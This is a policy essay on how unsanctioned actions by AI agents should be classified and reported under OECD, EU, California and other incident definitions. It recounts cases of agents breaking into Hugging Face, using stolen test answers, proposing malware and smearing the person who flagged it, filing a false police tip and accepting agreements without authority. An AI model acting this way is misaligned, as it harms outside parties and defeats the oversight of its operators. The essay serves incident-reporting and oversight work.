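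Participants in the OECD's early workshops agreed that a definition should cover events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm, so that people could learn from them. The experts later decided to count near misses as hazards because they had found it too difficult to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing an incident.

That worry was reasonable. The AI Incident Database, which records whether harm occurred or was narrowly missed, lists 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown". Some of the unclear entries may be due to news reports that gave little detail, but a government that relied on such reports would have the same problem.

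The 2024 paper also dropped the 2023 draft's condition that an event is a near miss only if harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". It requires only that the event could have led to an incident. This change matters for agents. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's records and a permission check stops it. Under the 2023 draft, this blocked attempt would not have been a near miss, but under the 2024 text it can be a hazard.

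The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to certain harms, which would have included near misses. The version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 kept only "leads". The OECD aligned its definition of a serious AI incident with the narrower wording, so a near miss that the 2021 proposal would have treated as a serious incident could count only as a hazard under the OECD definitions.

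### Where other definitions put near misses

Dixon and Frase group near misses with incidents, as does the AIID. This is a considered disagreement with the OECD, whose paper thanks Heather Frase and Sean McGregor, a co-author of the AIID's current guide, for their feedback.

Dixon and Frase adopt the OECD's definition of an incident but divide what it calls hazards into two categories, near misses and hazards. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, either by chance or because something intercepted it. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet produced an event. They would make reporting mandatory for incidents and near misses and suggest voluntary reporting for hazards, since too many reports about risks could overwhelm the system. Under these rules, AISI would have to report its agents' actions, while a laboratory that had only left a test machine connected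 to the internet could choose whether to report it.

The AIID is stricter about what counts as a near miss. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, require that something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is an incident, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The maintainer who refused the agent's code had no part in AISI's test, so the AISI case would probably be an incident in the AIID. Some cases are harder to classify because the guide's idea of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so a supervisor who rejects an agent's request might count as part of the system.

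The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, by contrast, puts near misses in a separate category, as *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains. These are events that could have compromised data or services but were "successfully prevented", and reporting them is voluntary.

| Definition | Where a near miss belongs | What prevented the harm | Does a blocked attempt count as a near miss? |
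|---|---|---|---|
| OECD draft in the 2023 stocktaking | Its own level, between hazard and incident | Circumstance, not a safety measure | No |
| OECD, 2024 | Hazard | Not specified | Yes, if it could have led to an incident |
| Dixon and Frase, 2025 | Its own type, grouped with incidents | Chance or interception | Yes, if it could have led to harm |
| AIID guide, 2026 | Incident | Something independent of the AI system | Usually not, if a built-in safeguard worked as designed |
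| EU NIS2 directive | Its own category | Successful prevention | Yes, if it could have compromised data or services |

The label matters mainly because lawmakers attach duties to it. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on the harm, but none of these apply to a near miss. The label does not have to determine whether reporting is mandatory, though. Dixon and Frase and the NIS2 directive both have a separate term for near misses, yet they reach opposite conclusions about whether reporting them should be mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near-miss reporting as one of several design choices that suit some systems better than others.

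Labels also affect which events researchers study. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose, pooled records from the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection. It screened out hazards and events without harm, but only among events that appeared in the OECD's monitor and neither of the other collections. A near miss could therefore stay in the data if the AIID had recorded it, but not if only the OECD's monitor had.

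### Three things under one word

The main objection to the hazard view is that the OECD's word covers too much. It can refer to:

- a standing condition, such as an open network connection on a machine that runs agents
- an event that ended without harm, such as the attempt to insert malicious code
- a general risk, because the OECD includes "AI-related risks" that could lead to incidents.

Safety engineering usually reserves "hazard" for the source of harm. Perset and colleagues quote the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and has separate terms for a "hazardous event" and a "hazardous situation". In those terms, the open connection in AISI's test was a hazard, the agent's attempt to insert the code was a hazardous event, and the people exposed to it were in a hazardous situation. Usage varies, and the UN's climate panel, for example,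 applies "hazard" to the potential occurrence of a damaging event or trend. Still, an engineer who reads that an AI hazard occurred last July could reasonably ask how a source of harm can occur.

The choice of meaning matters because each one calls for a different response. A technician can quickly close an open connection. A finished event needs an investigation, and perhaps a warning to the people it affected. A general risk may need research or a change of policy. The choice also affects counting. One badly controlled connection might lead to 19 unsanctioned actions and another to none for years, so a total that mixes connections with actions is a poor measure of how often agents exceed their limits.

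The breadth already affects what the OECD's monitor includes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor's filters let through composite narratives, stories that explain a pattern and accounts of potential vulnerabilities, as well as discrete events.

Defenders of the definition can reply that the breadth is deliberate. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address, and the 2023 stocktaking had already listed flexibility as a goal. One government could require reports only of completed breaches while another also inspected risky setups, a choice they would not have had under a narrower shared definition.

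The reply addresses the fear of overreach well, because a broad category places no duty on anyone until a government attaches one. It does much less to keep countries' figures comparable, because governments that chose different parts of the category would need names for those parts, and the OECD provides none. Two countries could publish yearly totals of AI hazards while counting different things, which would defeat much of the purpose of a common vocabulary.

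The experts merged near misses with hazards because they found it hard to judge how close an event had come to causing harm. The OECD could still have kept events apart from conditions, because it is much easier to establish whether an event happened. A breach is a particular action at a particular time and often leaves a log entry, whereas a condition such as an open connection can last for months without being used.

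The objection is therefore a good reason to keep more detailed records, but it does not show that a harmless breach falls outside the definition. Record keepers can already add this detail by stating whether a hazard was an event, a circumstance or a series of events. The AISI case would then need two entries. One would cover the series of events between 25 and 28 July, which is over. The other would cover a circumstance, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, which existed before any agent exploited it and would have remained if AISI had only stopped the runs.

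## The view that many such breaches are already AI incidents

A second view is that many of these breaches did a little harm, which is enough to make them incidents under the OECD's definition. The hazard label fits best when a breach did no harm at all, and the organisations that report breaches rarely claim that. AISI acknowledged some limited effects, and Anthropic called the impact of its October cases "minimal" in a report quoted by The Business Times.

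### The missing minimum

The OECD paper's wording gives this view good initial support. Its summary says that harm from AI systems can range from minor to severe. The definition of an ordinary incident covers "any of" the listed harms without mentioning their size. Size comes up only in the commentary on serious AI incidents, a subset that the OECD intends for "substantial, material incidents". If ordinary incidents also had to be substantial and material, it would be unclear why the OECD needed a separate subset.

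The harm can also be indirect, as when an agent's actions lead somebody to spend money. The OECD counts financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so a breach might be an incident if someone has to pay for an investigation, a software maintainer loses hours to a malicious proposal, or someone has to remove the agent's fake accounts.

However, even a small harm has to be of a listed kind. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells an Australian news report about a man who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent removed another customer from the list to do this, and then could not put that person back. The other customer was slightly worse off, but a place on a waiting list is not obviously property, and losing it injures nobody. If the customer had paid for the place and lost the money, the event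 would be an AI incident, even if the fee was only a few dollars.

### Whether unauthorised access is a harm in itself

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. An agent that does this without altering anything or costing anyone money causes an AI incident only if the access itself, or reading the data, is one of the harms the OECD lists.

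Access alone is probably not harm to property. The law often treats trespass as a wrong even if the trespasser breaks nothing, but the OECD's category requires harm to the property, and a computer that works as it did before has not obviously been harmed. The answer changes if the agent alters something. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had changed another company's internal systems during a test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), though Meta has not explained what the model changed.

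The classification may also change if the agent reads something whose value depends on secrecy. A password that a stranger has seen is no longer secure, so its owner has to replace it. Copying can also be a harm, because the OECD places violations of intellectual property rights under its third category of harm, its fourth, or both. An agent that downloads a company's private source code may infringe copyright even if no one uses the copy.

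### Computer-misuse law

Breaking into a computer is often illegal, but the OECD's third category covers only breaches of laws "intended to protect" fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The main American law against unauthorised access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* suggests the Act may be relevant to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, since both involved real outside systems.

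The act fits the OECD's category poorly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how the act applies to AI agents in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The judges relied in part on the statute's anti-hacking purpose, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026). A law against hacking mainly protects an owner's control over a machine. It arguably also protects the privacy of anyone whose data is on the machine, much as a law against burglary protects privacy. But if every law that happened to benefit some right qualified, the OECD's restriction would exclude very little.

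The same ruling makes it uncertain whether anyone breaks this law when an agent oversteps. Perplexity's shopping agent worked through the customer's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026). The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard*, 2026). The statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and when an agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter, it is hard to say who that person is. The court limited its decision to the facts before it, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents were not working through a customer's browser, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for those companies.

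California's lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify the law but not whether such breaches are incidents under the OECD definitions. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state argues OpenAI broke an unfair competition law, partly by allowing agents to access other organisations' systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Even if California won, a law on unfair business practices does not obviously protect fundamental rights. The nuisance claim also relies partly on potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users, and the OECD classes events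 that could cause harm as hazards.

### Personal data and terms of service

There is a much stronger case that reading personal data is a listed harm. The OECD cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a well-known example of a law concerned with privacy and other fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it disclosed when collecting the data, or for compatible ones. Mondaq's *It Reads Your Email, Files Your Claims, And Never Asks Permission* (2026) argues that an agent handling personal information performs the act that privacy law regulates, so a breach of the law does not require a leak.

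A breach of such an obligation is itself a harm in the OECD's third category, even if nobody loses money or suffers distress. When Claude Opus 4.6 viewed one person's information on an outside organisation's machine, the viewing alone may have made the event an AI incident.

The OECD refers to "the applicable law", so the same event could be an incident in one country and not in another. Privacy laws in about 25 American states also limit what businesses may use personal data for, but it is less clear that these consumer laws protect a fundamental right in the OECD's sense.

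A website's terms of service are a contract, and breaching them usually falls outside the third category. According to Mondaq, breach of contract may still be the most immediate legal claim when an agent violates a platform's rules, and the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to pursue such claims. A website's owner could therefore win a lawsuit over an event that the OECD's list of harms does not cover.

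The exception is a breach of terms that costs the owner money. Southern describes two cases in which Claude Mythos 5 reached public data available only for a fee. If the agencies would otherwise have received the fees, they lost money, and both events are AI incidents. If Anthropic would otherwise have gone without the data, the agencies lost nothing. The definition doesn't specify which of these alternatives to compare the events with.

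### The Hugging Face intrusion

The argument is strongest for the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the company later found that the only customer content the agents accessed was the solutions to their own test, stored in five datasets.

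OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, added that the agents downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

Under the four-question test, the Hugging Face intrusion is an AI incident at the second question on two grounds, either of which is enough. Copying private code may violate intellectual property rights. The intrusion also led to financial harm, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. The OECD's own monitor also labels the event an incident.

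The case also shows why an early finding of no harm should be provisional. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face's reassuring findings cover only what its investigators examined. For example, they saw no bulk extraction in the logs they reviewed, but data could still have left the company's systems. A record keeper who classified the intrusion in mid-July would not have known about the four repositories.

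### The AISI test, the police tip and the data-use agreement

The answer for AISI's test depends on whether small burdens on other people count as harm. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies one of the people affected as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. After Demir warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code contained malware, the agent posted from a second fake account to discredit him.

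The OECD counts reputational harm to an individual under its third category, in relation to a breach of fundamental rights. The agent plainly attempted such harm, but the maintainer refused the code and there is no report that anyone thought less of Demir. The other possible harm is the time that GitHub's staff, Demir and the maintainer spent dealing with the agent. GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had contacted. Staff time costs a business money. A volunteer's unpaid evening is harder to describe as a financial loss, although a security consultant would have charged for the same work.

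The OECD also lists misinformation under the third category, but only in relation to a breach of fundamental rights, and it is hard to identify a person whose rights were affected by the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the web page had not described a suspect, according to Southern. The analysis would be different if the tip had named a neighbour. The only possible harm here is the time the department spent on the matter after hearing from Anthropic.

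The data-use agreement has the weakest claim of the four to being an incident. An obligation the operator did not choose is not a listed harm, and accepting the terms did not itself cost anything. Harm might follow if the operator had to pay under the agreement, or misused personal data because it did not know what it had supposedly agreed to. Until something like that happens, the agreement fails the second question, and whether it is a hazard depends on the third.

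### The objection that few hazards would remain

The main objection to this view is that it would make nearly every recorded breach an incident. People generally record a breach because somebody noticed and investigated it, which takes time. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, and each presumably had to check its systems.

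In less severe cases, agents used public websites as message boards. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* lists a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers among them. OpenAI describes such cases as "lower-severity abuse". If a few minutes spent deleting an agent's messages counts as harm to property, these cases belong in the same category as an agent wiping out a company's records.

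The OECD's text also supports the objection, because it classes near misses as hazards. The 2023 draft gives the example of a self-driving car that failed to stop at an intersection. The manufacturer would have to investigate even a near miss like this, and that would cost money. If the cost made the event an incident, only near misses that nobody investigated would still count as hazards, and few of those would ever be recorded. This reading is probably wrong, because it excludes most of the near misses that the OECD deliberately classed as hazards.

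It would also make the label depend on how people reacted to the breach. The false tip would have been a hazard for over two months and then become an incident in October, when Anthropic told the police and they looked into it. If the police had ignored the notice, the tip would have remained a hazard. Reputational damage raises a similar problem, because the OECD does not exclude damage to the organisation that ran the agent. A company could turn a harmless breach into an AI incident by publishing an honest, embarrassing report, which is a strange result for definitions meant to help people learn from failures.

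### Reading in a threshold

One could reply to the objection by assuming that an ordinary incident must involve more than trivial harm. The wording on serious incidents counts against this assumption, though most people would find it sensible. A government could reduce paperwork by not requiring reports of small losses, but those events would still be incidents, so the objection would remain.

A cost threshold would not reliably separate harmful breaches from harmless ones either. Hugging Face's investigators analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. An equally thorough investigation could cost far more than a small theft, even if it found that the agent had done nothing harmful. The threshold could then count the harmless breach as an incident while excluding the theft.

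Another possible rule would require evidence of harm but no minimum amount. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in which tangible harm must involve observable injury, loss or damage. Such a rule would exclude speculation about what an agent might have read or copied, but not response costs, which can be observed in records such as a forensic firm's invoice.

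### Separating the response from the harm

The other reply, that money spent responding to a breach is not part of the harm, is too broad as a general rule. Even indirect harm counts, and if an agent exposes a password, the cost of replacing it is a fairly direct result.

A narrower version of this view works better. It counts the cost of repairing what an agent did but not the cost of finding out what it did. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, which was repair, while its forensic work was investigation. It also began replacing other credentials and improved its alerts to guard against future harm. The OECD does not draw this distinction, but the distinction fits both its broad wording on indirect harm and its clarification that near misses are hazards.

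The choice of reading changes the result for three of the four cases:

| Case | Any cost counts | Only material harm counts | Repair counts, inquiry does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| AISI's test | Incident | Hazard | Very small incident, because GitHub had to remove accounts and files |
| False police tip | Incident once the police spent time on it | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
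| Data-use agreement | Incident, because Anthropic had to review it | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The entry for AISI's test in the last column looks odd, since removing a few files was the least important part of what happened. But the labels can overlap. The files had to be cleaned up, but the malicious code did not spread, so a register that accepts two labels can record a trivial incident and a much graver hazard. If it accepts only one, "incident" would be correct on this reading, but sorting the register by the harm that occurred would then put an attempted attack on public software among the minor clean-up jobs.

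## The view that a breach should be recorded whether or not harm is plausible

The OECD's definitions classify a breach as a hazard or an incident based on harm. A third view is that the breach should be recorded in its own right, because an agent acted outside its limits and the people responsible for it would want to know. On this view, the deletion of Emily's promotional messages should be logged even if nobody can describe how it could plausibly lead to a listed harm.

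This view is a proposal to go beyond the OECD's definitions, which exclude any breach that could not plausibly lead to harm. The case for recording such breaches anyway comes mainly from computer security and the chemical industry. Both fields define an event by a loss of control and assess any damage afterwards.

### Computer security

US federal law has defined security incidents this way since 2014. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, which covers the information security of federal agencies, an occurrence is an incident if it jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable use policy.

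The policy test does not require damage. An official who plugs a private memory stick into a government laptop against the rules causes an incident even if the stick is empty. It is hard to tell from the OECD's list of harms whether unauthorised access alone counts, but the jeopardy test settles this for security purposes. The statute describes confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access to information, so an agent that reads restricted data without lawful authority has jeopardised confidentiality, whether or not anyone loses money.

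A federal agency could apply the same tests to an outsider's agent. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. If submitting them broke the law or the department's rules for using the form, the department still had an incident.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a slightly narrower list in *Where to Report a Cyber Incident*. It counts a breach of security policy only if the breach affects a system's integrity or availability. It counts attempts to gain unauthorised access whether or not they have such an effect, so an agent's failed attempt to use a stolen password would still qualify.

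The UK government has also argued against waiting for damage before requiring a report. *Incident reporting*, a factsheet on its cyber security bill, criticises the existing rules for making an attack reportable only when it disrupts a service, and not when the attacker merely gets into the network. Regulators therefore never hear about a range of intrusions.

During its test on the open internet, AISI also acted before it knew whether any harm had resulted. It declared a "security incident" after finding that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public project, then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI took days to review what the agents had done, and only then could it report that it had found no resulting harm. A definition based on harm would have been of little use to its staff when they first had to respond.

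### Loss of containment

Refineries and chemical plants use a simpler trigger. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines a loss of primary containment as any unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it. The definition explicitly includes steam, hot water and compressed air. A leak counts even if a dike around the tank catches all of it, and so does an unplanned discharge through a relief valve that worked as designed.

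An agent's permissions are a little like the tank, and a sandbox is like the dike. An agent that overwrites files its user told it to leave alone has passed the first barrier, even if the sandbox keeps every effect on the test machine. Under the petroleum industry's approach, that breach would be worth counting.

However, the industry does not report every leak. The guide asks companies to report events in two tiers, according to their consequences or the amount released. Fire damage reaches Tier 1 at $100,000 and Tier 2 at $2,500. A large enough release also qualifies, even if it injures nobody and damages nothing. Outdoors, the Tier 1 threshold for a release within an hour is 5 kg for the most toxic materials and 500 kg for a flammable gas.

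The guide's accounting rules also give some support to counting repair costs, but not the cost of an inquiry, as part of the harm. When companies calculate fire damage, they include repairs and clean-up but leave out emergency response and inspections to assess the damage.

A register of AI breaches shouldn't copy the petroleum industry so closely that it records only escapes. AISI stresses that its agents did not escape from their sandbox, because it had deliberately given them internet access. Such a register would therefore omit their breach.

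The guide also exempts research laboratories but covers pilot plants. That exemption would exclude most known agent cases, because only one of the 22 events in Bouke's audit came from ordinary use.

### What triggers a report today

Most AI law applies only after harm occurs. The main exceptions are a narrow category in several American states and a White House instruction that seems to have no stated penalty yet.

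| Rule | Whom it covers | What triggers a report | Could a breach without harm trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, which requires one of four listed outcomes | Only if it infringes a legal duty that protects fundamental rights |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear |
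| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, if a model deceives its developer and meets further conditions |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as in California | The same |
| White House requirement, October 2026 | AI companies | A security incident involving their models | Apparently yes |

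#### The European Union

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, revised the EU AI Act but kept its definition of a serious incident. It changed the definition of a safety component and added two classes of smaller company. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

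Three of the four outcomes in the EU definition of a serious incident must be serious or involve a death. The other is an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", and the definition sets no minimum severity for it. An agent that unlawfully opened one person's file might therefore cause a serious incident. But the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems, and a general coding agent in a company's own test is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

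The code of practice is voluntary and covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of storage. Reasonable suspicion that their model was involved is enough to start the five-day period.

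The code gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own wording, and the Act requires one of the four outcomes. So although the five-day rule appears to make a break-in reportable whether or not harm follows, on a strict reading it only sets a deadline for breaches that are already serious incidents. The code also defines near misses, but treats them as supporting data for a report on a more serious event.

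#### California and New York

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues explain that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. Even a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

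The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version uses California's definition instead, as does Illinois's SB 315.

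The conditions in the fourth category are hard to meet together. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply them to the intrusion into Hugging Face:

- **Deception of the developer** is possible, since the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything.
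- **The evaluation exception** arguably does not apply. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company.
- **Increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet. The law has in mind more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and the intrusion was a long way from that.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, conclude that the intrusion was arguably not reportable. METR later found that the agents knew Hugging Face was out of scope. That finding makes the breach clearer, but it doesn't settle whether the agents were deceptive, because an agent can knowingly exceed its permissions without hiding it.

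AISI's case fits the category even less well, because California's definition requires a model to deceive its own developer. The agent deceived a software maintainer, and a government institute, not the model's developer, ran the test. The false tip to the Philadelphia police could have misled detectives, but it was not an attempt to get around Anthropic's monitoring.

#### The White House

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force requires AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

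RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, says that the group called notification a critical national security duty and that it would not tolerate late reports. Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic, and the administration expected redress for those affected. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account of the requirement does not specify how the government will monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

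The White House provides the clearest example of an authority applying one of the five triggers to the 2026 cases. It applied the trigger to events whose impact Anthropic called minimal, and it objected to the unauthorised use of other people's systems. In practice, that is close to a breach-based rule, but it only covers breaches that affect someone outside the company, because otherwise the company has no affected parties to notify.

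California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes a different legal approach, and a ruling on the reported claims would not establish whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

### Reporting before the facts are in

Arnold and Llerena's best argument for earlier reporting is that a developer cannot tell whether California's law applies until it knows whether a model was deceptive and whether the model has become more dangerous. A report and an investigation are supposed to answer those questions.

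They would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Reportable events would include unexpected ones and those that showed advanced hacking or biological abilities or a security failure. Loss of control and model theft would always be reportable, even without harm. This rule would cover some events that a breach-based rule would miss, such as a model showing a surprising ability while staying within its permissions. It would also leave out breaches from which nobody would learn anything new, such as an agent's unwanted file deletion after many similar ones.

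Two bills in Congress would use other triggers. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. Companies and researchers could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

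The bill's word "increases" might exclude many harmless breaches that are valuable for what they reveal. Claude Mythos 5 increased the risk to anyone who might download the booby-trapped software package it published, but another agent that accepted a data-use agreement without authority mostly revealed an existing risk. California's word "demonstrates" suits such breaches better, although its law undoes this advantage by requiring the risk to be catastrophic.

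The bill's definition of a security incident doesn't help much either, because it concerns people extracting information about an AI system or manipulating it, rather than an agent breaking into somebody else's computer.

The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, ties reporting to the operator's response. As Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, it would require companies to be able to shut down their models or suspend access to them, and to report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of using that ability. A shutdown or suspension would be easy to identify, but a company that reacted quickly would have to file a report even though one that let its agent carry on would not.

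### A security report for agents

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues published the most detailed recent proposal on what a security report about an agent should contain. Two editorial authors compared AI agents with other AI systems and drew on comments from 23 experts in universities and industry. Contributors Heather Frase and Sean McGregor have also written on how to classify near misses.

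The proposal starts from the observation that an agent's failure usually unfolds over many steps. A single input and output may explain why a chatbot gave a bad answer, but to explain a break-in, an investigator needs the sequence of tool calls and messages, and what the agent read from or wrote to its memory. If several agents were involved, the report should also show which agent delegated work to which.

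EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack could outlast them. Ordinary delays in detection could outlast them too. Anthropic's intrusion of January 2026 was discovered only after the company's July review, by which time a log kept for the minimum period might have been deleted.

More detailed reports could also leak personal data or trade secrets, and the experts expect attackers to target the reporting systems.

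The proposal is mainly about agents that someone else has attacked, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. In the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the agent was the attacker and its operator was not the victim, which reverses the usual roles in a security report. They say their way of describing agents could also be used for these cases, which they cite as evidence that such descriptions are needed. The proposal is therefore more useful for deciding what to write in a report than when to file one.

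### Strict and lax operators

The number of breaches depends partly on the permissions an operator sets. Suppose two companies use the same agent for the same work. One forbids it to change anything outside a project folder and records 40 breaches in a month, while the other sets no limits and so records none. A breach register would make the careful company look more dangerous, and that company could reduce its count by removing the rule.

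Computer security has the same problem. TeamDynamix's help-desk template *What is an incident?* defines an incident as a violation of an explicit or implied security policy, but acknowledges that these policies vary among organisations.

Whether a breach has to violate written instructions would have made a large difference in 2026. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had written down the limits that mattered most in their hacking tests, so if only written instructions counted, neither would have had much to record. Counting the evident scope of a task would include both cases, but it would also lead to more arguments about what was evident.

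A better solution is to give more weight to limits the operator does not control. Hugging Face had not allowed OpenAI's agents into its production systems, and OpenAI's prompts could not have changed that. The phrase "without lawful authority" in the US statute is consistent with this approach. A register of breaches against outsiders would treat strict and lax operators much more equally. It would include the intrusions and AISI's case, but not the Replit deletion, where the limit was Lemkin's instruction about his own database.

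The objection is therefore strong for breaches inside an operator's own systems but fairly weak for breaches that affect someone else's. To cover both, a regulator could require every operator to set certain basic limits. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if the law requires companies to report what a risk assessment finds but sets no minimum standard for doing one, it rewards companies that don't look very hard.

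The same is true of searching for breaches. Anthropic found its first three intrusions only by reviewing old test runs, and a company that did no such review would have had nothing to disclose. This problem also affects harm-based registers, but less often, because victims tend to complain if they notice what happened.

### Too many small breaches

Agents might overstep often enough to make a register of breaches useless. At the rate in Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would record about 190 breaches. Ordinary work probably gives agents fewer opportunities to overstep than tests designed to provide them.

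Somebody would have to check the recorded breaches. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of alerts already create a lot of work for reviewers, and that this may get worse as AI systems grow. Automatic monitoring would also miss many events, so a breach register could easily be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and monitors detected the rest.

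The petroleum industry defines events broadly but reports only the larger ones. An AI company could likewise record every breach in its own logs, report those above a threshold and publish a yearly total for the rest. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar. They would let companies combine and anonymise reports, and would accept a wide range of reportable events if each report took little effort.

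The threshold is hard to choose because breaches by agents have no standard unit of measurement like the kilogram. Counting files would make deleting 50 promotional emails look worse than stealing one administrator's password. The petroleum guide sets separate thresholds for different materials, so that toxic gas is treated more strictly than hot water. A register could similarly treat a working password more strictly than promotional email.

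However, a threshold of that kind depends on potential harm, which weakens the claim that a register can ignore harm altogether. It does not undermine the more modest view that operators should log every breach themselves, but that whether they need to tell anyone else depends on the potential harm.

### A second scheme alongside the OECD's

A separate scheme for recording breaches could make national rules less compatible. When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, it said that the EU sought to align its approach with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. If some countries counted breaches while others counted incidents and hazards, their totals would not be meaningfully comparable.

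Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from classifications. Definitions that differ between jurisdictions cause friction because they determine who has to do what. Different classifications of the same events cause much less friction, since each can serve a different purpose and a database can use several at once. A breach label that only describes an event is a classification. Once a government requires companies to report every event with that label, the label starts to work as a definition and causes the same friction when jurisdictions differ.

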